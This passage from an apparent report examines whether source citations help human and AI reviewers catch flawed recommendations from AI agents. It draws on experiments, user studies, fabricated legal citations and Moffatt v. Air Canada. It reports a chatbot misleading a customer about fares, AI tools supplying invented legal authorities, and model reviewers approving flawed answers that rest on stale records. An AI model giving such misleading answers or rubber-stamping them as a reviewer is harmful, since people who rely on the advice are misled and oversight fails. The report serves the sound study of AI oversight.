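In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" wording, the model approved the answer without objecting. All four models also did worse with the record when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half, though 12 of the 24 replacements were the same. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but helped little or not at all.

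When the record was described as an unverified note or came with a warning that it was incomplete, three models again caught most of the problems they had started to miss, although Claude's improvement could be chance. False alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged no updated documents under the "in force" wording, but 10 with the unverified note and 8 with the warning. These models seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing one against the other. In a later run, Shah and colleagues let the models report conflicts between the record and the documents. Gemini reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 citations, and the others for 3 or fewer.

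These results show a risk in using the same register for the agent and its reviewer. If the purchasing firm's register doesn't show that finance's email replaced the wiki page, the agent may follow the page and the reviewer may approve its recommendation for the same reason. The results come from one collection of technical standards, and from abstracts rather than full documents. The models are also older than the best ones now available, and trusting an official register is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps.

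The main test was also easier than real review in one respect, because the models didn't have to find the newer document. The pilot, with 24 replacements for most models, shows how much having that document helps. Its score was the percentage of outdated citations caught minus the percentage of earlier-date answers wrongly flagged. Claude scored 21 when it saw only the citation, 25 when it could read the cited document, and 71 when it could read the newer one too. Access to the cited document alone hardly helped Claude, and it lowered Qwen's score from −38 to −69.

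### How often people open sources

People can be slow to check sources even when checking takes one click. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some received relevant links, and others received links taken at random from other people's questions.

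Participants checked citations for only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the participants who saw citations, 42.1% checked at least one. Even these figures are high, because holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as a check, whether or not the participant read the page.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations increased trust no more than one. Random links also increased trust, though less than relevant ones. The relevant links came from a web search that the software ran after the chatbot had answered, so they couldn't have influenced the answer. When participants checked random links, they rated the answers no higher than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73). Checking was also associated with lower trust in general, but the experiment can't show whether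 people checked because they had doubts or began to doubt after checking.

Other studies also find that people check few sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, the highest rates for any system. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyzed real browsing and found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to need checking, so the 1% is weak evidence of how often a manager would check the sources behind a $40,000 order.

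People describe themselves as more careful than the low rates of checking suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. These answers are consistent with low rates of checking, since someone who checks one answer in ten also verifies some of the time. A company's staff could therefore say truthfully that they check the agent's sources even if most recommendations go unchecked.

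### Professionals who review AI advice

Wrong advice also misleads professionals, who have more knowledge and more reason to be careful. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) had 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles each answer 45 difficult questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 answered without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

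Overall, the chatbot's suggestions raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. But on questions where some caseworkers received a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without help and about 19% with the wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, cutting accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They typically spent 37 seconds on a question, about the same as the control group.

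These caseworkers saw no sources, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. The experiment shows that professional knowledge alone is a weak safeguard, but it did not test whether citations would help. Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word quotations from the rules and are testing whether citations improve accuracy.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The 30% error rate was artificial, but the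 result shows that reviewers can follow bad advice even when they have the evidence in front of them.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial with cardiologists, is more encouraging. The cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They caught most of its false statements and made fewer errors overall with its help. In one case, the model mentioned a feature of the heart that the scan report did not explicitly state. A doctor can catch that error by comparing the answer with the report. It is more like giving Boston the Singapore limit, where the record is right and the agent is wrong, than following a stale page.

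Some professionals don't make even that comparison. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still growing each year despite sanctions. Some of the filers were people without lawyers, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had sound citations. A case that doesn't exist is about the easiest flaw to catch, because a search for it turns up nothing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that a US federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal claims from a research company's AI tool without confirming them.

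### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A source that contradicts an answer can fail to prevent a mistake even when it is one click away. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not apply after travel.

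Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare, which Air Canada refused. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The decision doesn't mention whether Moffatt opened it. Moffatt had also phoned the airline to ask how large the discount would be, but there was no evidence that the employee on that call explained the rule about applying after travel.

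Air Canada argued that its website had the correct information. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

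Moffatt could have seen the flaw by opening the linked page before booking, and might have avoided the mistake. But Moffatt would then have had two contradictory statements from the same company, with no sign of which was right. The link also doesn't show where the wrong answer came from, because the answer contradicted the linked page and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked.

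The ruling concerns a customer's duty to check, and a professional's duty can be stricter. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. An employee whose job is to approve purchases may have a duty closer to a lawyer's than to Moffatt's. In either case, a company can't assume that adding links to its agent's answers makes the reader responsible for errors.

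### Before a decision and after an incident

A reviewer checking advice before anyone acts on it doesn't need to know which document shaped it to tell whether it is right. The reviewer could ask finance for the current limit and reject the purchasing agent's advice without opening the log. This works only if someone checks and the source they consult reveals the flaw.

Earlier, an invented example had 24 bad recommendations among 1,000. Suppose reviewers open the sources for 10% of answers, chosen at random, and can see the flaw in half of the bad ones they check. They would catch about one:

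24 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1.2

At five minutes per answer, the 100 checks would take more than eight hours. To catch a quarter of the bad recommendations, reviewers would have to check half of all answers, which would take almost 42 hours. The firm could do better by checking only answers that let someone skip an approval on a large order. Agents that could make only a limited number of checks also did better when they prioritized memories about limits on the actions they were considering.

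A model reviewer could open all the sources, but it may raise many false alarms. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors in excerpts from legal briefs and took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of objections that were right, was 55.0%. If the two percentages cover the same set of objections, only about 41% of its objections were right.

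After an incident, the investigator has time, has only one recommendation to examine and usually knows what went wrong. Once the purchasing firm discovers that the $40,000 order broke the $25,000 limit, the $50,000 limit on the wiki page is obviously wrong. The investigator will almost certainly open the source, because their job is to find the error. The log and the evidence of what influenced the recommendation matter much more at this stage, because the firm has to find and correct whatever caused the mistake.

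| Premise | Checking before a decision | Investigating after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| The system recorded the sources | Helpful, but the reviewer can use another source | Essential |
| Those sources shaped the answer | Not needed to judge the advice | Essential for fixing the cause |
| The flaw is visible | Essential, and often false for a stale page or missing records | Easier to meet, because the harm shows what to look for |
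| Someone opens the sources | Essential, and often false | Usually true |

Tracing is therefore more dependable after an incident, as when Amazon connected an outage to advice from an outdated wiki. By then the first mistake has already happened, but tracing it can prevent another. Someone also has to notice the incident. If the delivery company sends its inspectors to the wrong depot, people may never learn that the ranking was false, in which case nobody will investigate.

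### Showing the flaw instead of a link

Companies can make checking easier by putting the evidence next to the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. Each participant judged eight claims and could open two evidence documents in the same window. Most named the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the system was right or wrong. In an earlier study the researchers cite, which used links to outside pages, participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The two studies used different tasks, and people whose only task is to judge a claim have more reason to read the evidence than a busy manager does.

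Participants used the evidence less when the system also explained its verdict, which could be a problem if the explanation is wrong. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on AI advisers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. They found few direct studies of people using such advisers in real organizations.

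Quoting the wiki page beside the answer would save the manager a click, but the outdated limit would look as sound in the quotation as it does on the page. It would be more useful to show both limits: "The wiki page gives $50,000. Finance's email of 1 March 2025 replaced this with $25,000." Shah and colleagues' pilot suggests this would help when the reviewers are AI models. When the models also saw the newer document's notice that it replaced the old one, Claude's score rose from 71 to 92 and Gemini's from 92 to 100, though Qwen's stayed at −2. Nobody has run the same test with people. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares ways of helping people judge AI output, notes that showing the case for and against a claim may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

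This display works only if someone has recorded that the email replaced the page, or if software has found the conflict. Otherwise, the display should not label the page current. It could instead show what the software searched and found, for example that the policy register lists no replacement but doesn't cover email. The manager would then know to ask finance.
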